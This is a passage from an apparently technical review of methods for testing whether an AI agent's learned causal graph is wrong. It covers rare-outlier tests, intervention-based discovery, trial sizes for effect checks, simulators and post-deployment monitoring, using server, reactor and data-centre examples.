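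The intervals used in effect checks can also contain the true effect less often than they should. On simulated systems in *FADO* (2026), nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the effects of true causes 83% of the time in linear systems where the data determine the effect, but only 25% of the time where the data don't determine it.

### Learning from a single failure

A rare failure can do some of the work of an experiment, because it pushes a variable to a value that it seldom has. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, base a test on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. For every variable except the one where the event began, the test computes how improbable such an extreme value would be, given its parents in the graph. If the smallest of these L probabilities is q, the p-value for the whole graph is

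1 − (1 − q)^L.

Suppose a power failure removes 8 units of capacity from the servers while the number of jobs stays normal. The delay rises by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and deviations that large normally occur about 4 times in 100,000 (q = 0.00004). In the learned graph A → M ← H, capacity does not affect delay, so nothing explains the rise. With L = 2, the p-value is 0.00008, so this single event is enough to reject the graph.

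The test can also expose a hidden confounder. If a fault raises the data centre's clock speed by 8 units, the safety margin falls by about 8, but the regression predicts a rise of 4. The gap is about five times the usual prediction error.

Cancelling effects can still hide a wrong graph. A surge of 8 units in jobs changes the delay by only 0.16, which looks normal under that graph. In their power analysis, Orchard and colleagues therefore assume that the event produces outliers in every downstream variable. The engineers must also know where the event began, or at least how many variables it could have started from. They can't select an event because it looks anomalous and then use the same anomaly as evidence against the graph.

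### Setting variables by hand

Setting one variable is sometimes enough to expose a wrong graph. If engineers choose the clock speed at random, high speeds no longer coincide with cold air, and the margin falls by 1 for each unit increase in speed. Setting the reactor's valve at random also reveals its effect on the temperature, because the valve no longer moves to offset disturbances.

The server model requires a second intervention because the autoscaler still responds when engineers set only the number of jobs. If they also hold capacity fixed, they can measure the direct effect of 0.5.

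*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* turns this idea into a discovery method. Its assumption, intervention-immediacy faithfulness, requires that setting A change C only when a direct arrow from A to C is the only route left between them, possibly because the experimenter holds other variables fixed. In linear models with tests that compare averages, the version with a margin requires only that every coefficient be at least λ in absolute value. Among models with ten arrows whose coefficients are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 10% violate this at λ = 0.01. In Uhler and colleagues' simulations, about 90% of similar models violated λ-strong-faithfulness at the same λ, though that condition applies λ to partial correlations instead of coefficients.

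The method has two steps:

1. Set each variable in turn and record which others change. Draw an arrow to each of these, then add an arrow from any variable to everything it can reach along the arrows.
2. Go through the arrows one at a time. For an arrow from A to C, hold all other possible parents of C fixed and set A again. If C doesn't change, delete the arrow.

In the server model, setting the jobs measurably changes the capacity, and setting the capacity changes the delay. The first step therefore draws A → M and M → H. It also adds A → H, even though no test detected an effect of jobs on delay. The second step holds the capacity fixed, finds the effect of 0.5 and keeps A → H. A path check would already be correct after the first step, because the path through M is enough to show that jobs can affect delay.

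With ten variables, the method could need 10 experiments on single variables and up to 45 more, some of which hold eight variables fixed. If the engineers can control only a few variables at once, a variant keeps the arrows it can't check. Keeping those arrows leads to false alarms in a path check instead of false passes.

The paper simulates 30 random graphs with 10 variables and about 25 arrows, using 1,000 rows per experiment. When coefficients were at most 0.1 in size and each intervention shifted its variable by five standard deviations of the noise, the new method made about 6 mistakes per graph. PC and a competing method that also used experimental data made 15 to 19. This mainly shows that strong interventions make weak arrows visible. The paper presents it as a test of cancellation, but an indirect path through two such weak arrows has an effect of at most 0.01, so it can cancel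 only a very weak direct effect. The new method also received more experiments than the others. With shifts of only one standard deviation and coefficients up to 1, it did no better than the other methods.

The method assumes no feedback loops or hidden confounders, and the paper leaves cancellation by hidden confounders to future work. The interventions must completely override a variable's usual causes, so adding some servers by hand while the autoscaler keeps adjusting the total would not be enough. Tests that compare averages can miss an action that only makes the outcome more erratic, as can the generalised covariance measure.

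### How many trials one effect takes

Checking a single action can be much cheaper than learning the whole graph. Suppose that engineers randomly assign time periods to two groups and perform the action in only one. If the outcome has standard deviation σ within each group and the action changes its average by d, a 5% test detects the difference 80% of the time with about

m = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/d)²

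periods per group, assuming that the periods are independent. In a linear model, d is the effect per unit times the size of the change, so a change five times as large takes 25 times fewer periods:

| Experiment on the server model | Change in delay (d) | Periods per group |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of jobs, autoscaler working | 0.02 | 53,000 |
| Five more units of jobs, autoscaler working | 0.10 | 2,100 |
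| One more unit of jobs, capacity held fixed | 0.50 | 63 |

To pass an effect check, a trial must show that the confidence bound on the harm is below the limit, so finding no harm isn't enough. With a one-sided 95% bound and an 80% chance of approving a safe action, the trial needs about 12.4 · (σ/g)² periods per group, where g is the gap between the true effect and the limit. In the online shop, the limit is 0.2 and σ is about 1. The trial therefore needs about 310 periods per group if the action has no effect on the checkout queue, but about 4,900 if the true effect is 0.15, which is still safe.

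Rare disasters are harder to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes a shutdown less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 uses without a shutdown. Even an action with a true rate of one in 2,000 would pass this test only 22% of the time.

### What a trial leaves open

Some of these trials would cause the harm that the check is meant to prevent. Freezing an autoscaler in a busy shop is risky, and nobody would randomly switch off a reactor's temperature control. For such actions, Rovai's verifier returns ABSTAIN instead of EXPERIMENT. Engineers can then use only the worst case over the equivalence class and sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders.

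A careful trial may also measure effects under the wrong conditions. An experiment with the autoscaler running correctly doesn't measure the effect of jobs once the autoscaler reaches its limit. A full rollout could reach that limit on the first day, even if a small trial never did. Applying the result elsewhere still requires causal knowledge of which mechanisms stay the same.

A simulator lets researchers run dangerous trials without risk, but the results depend on how it was built. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Safe World Models* that the evidence from a model used as an evaluator depends on how independent the model is of the system under test and on whether its simulated conditions cover the real ones. A simulator fitted to the data-centre log without the air temperature would give the wrong effect of +0.5, no matter how many trials were run. A simulator based on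 the physics of heat would be a better test, because its errors would have a different source. Wang and colleagues note that physics simulators may come with explicit assumptions under which they are valid, whereas learned ones depend on their data and on how well they generalise.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once the agent is running, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens. This catches some errors that no earlier test could, but only after the agent has acted on them.

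The data-centre agent raises the clock speed by one unit because its model predicts a gain of 0.5 in the safety margin. If it does so regardless of the air temperature, the margin falls by 1 on average, so the predictions are wrong by 1.5 on average. The air temperature and other noise make the margin vary with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The monitor therefore needs about 35 such actions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and each action lowers the margin by 1 on average. If the first action could cause a shutdown, the monitor would detect the error too late to prevent it.

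A changed mechanism can be hard to notice. Suppose the autoscaler freezes at its average capacity. Jobs then have their full direct effect on delay, but the variance of the delay falls slightly, from 1.36 to 1.25, so a monitor that tracks only the delay would not flag a problem. The correlation between jobs and delay rises from 0.02 to 0.45, which takes about 37 readings to detect, or a day and a half of hourly readings. A 5% test every hour would also raise about one false alarm a day. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 tests increases the detection time to about 100 readings, or four days. If the log includes capacity, the engineers could notice much sooner that it has stopped changing. Monitoring each mechanism in the graph is therefore better than monitoring only the protected variable.

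Cao and Bansal's filter, which steered the car out of the slippery zone, uses recent prediction errors to set an allowance for future ones and treats the worst state within that allowance as possible. They prove a limit on how often the real error exceeds the allowance. This limit applies to prediction errors rather than accidents, and it is loose over short runs. With the settings of their simulated robot arm, it is 30% of the time steps plus 17 more, or 47 steps in a run of 100. The limit holds for 95% of runs if new runs resemble those used for calibration.

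If the data-centre agent always raises the clock speed in cold air, as the operators did, the wrong model will keep predicting well and the monitor won't trigger an alarm.

The table summarises which errors each method can expose, given enough data.

| Method | Cancellation | Hidden confounder | Wrong direction | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherency score | Sometimes, if another test contradicts the graph | Sometimes, but not if every pair is confounded | Only if a test result contradicts it | No |
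| Comparison with shuffled graphs | Rarely, since one missing arrow changes little | Only if many implied independences fail | Not between equivalent graphs | No |
| Comparison across subsets of variables | Sometimes, with a suitable extra variable | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Resampling | No | No | Only if the direction varies between resamples | No |
| A single rare event | Not if the event begins where the cancelling routes begin | Yes, if the confounder didn't cause the event | Yes, if the effect is strong | Looks the same as a wrong graph |
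| Randomising the action | Gives the total effect but not the hidden direct one | Yes | Yes | Only under the conditions of the trial |
| Randomising the action with other variables held fixed | Yes | Yes, for the variables that the experimenter sets | Yes | Shows what happens if those variables stop responding |
| Trials in a simulator | Only if the simulator contains both effects | Only if the simulator contains the confounder | Only if the simulator has the right direction | Only if somebody simulates the change |
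| Monitoring | Only after the cancellation stops | After repeated actions that don't follow the confounder | After repeated actions | Yes, with a delay |
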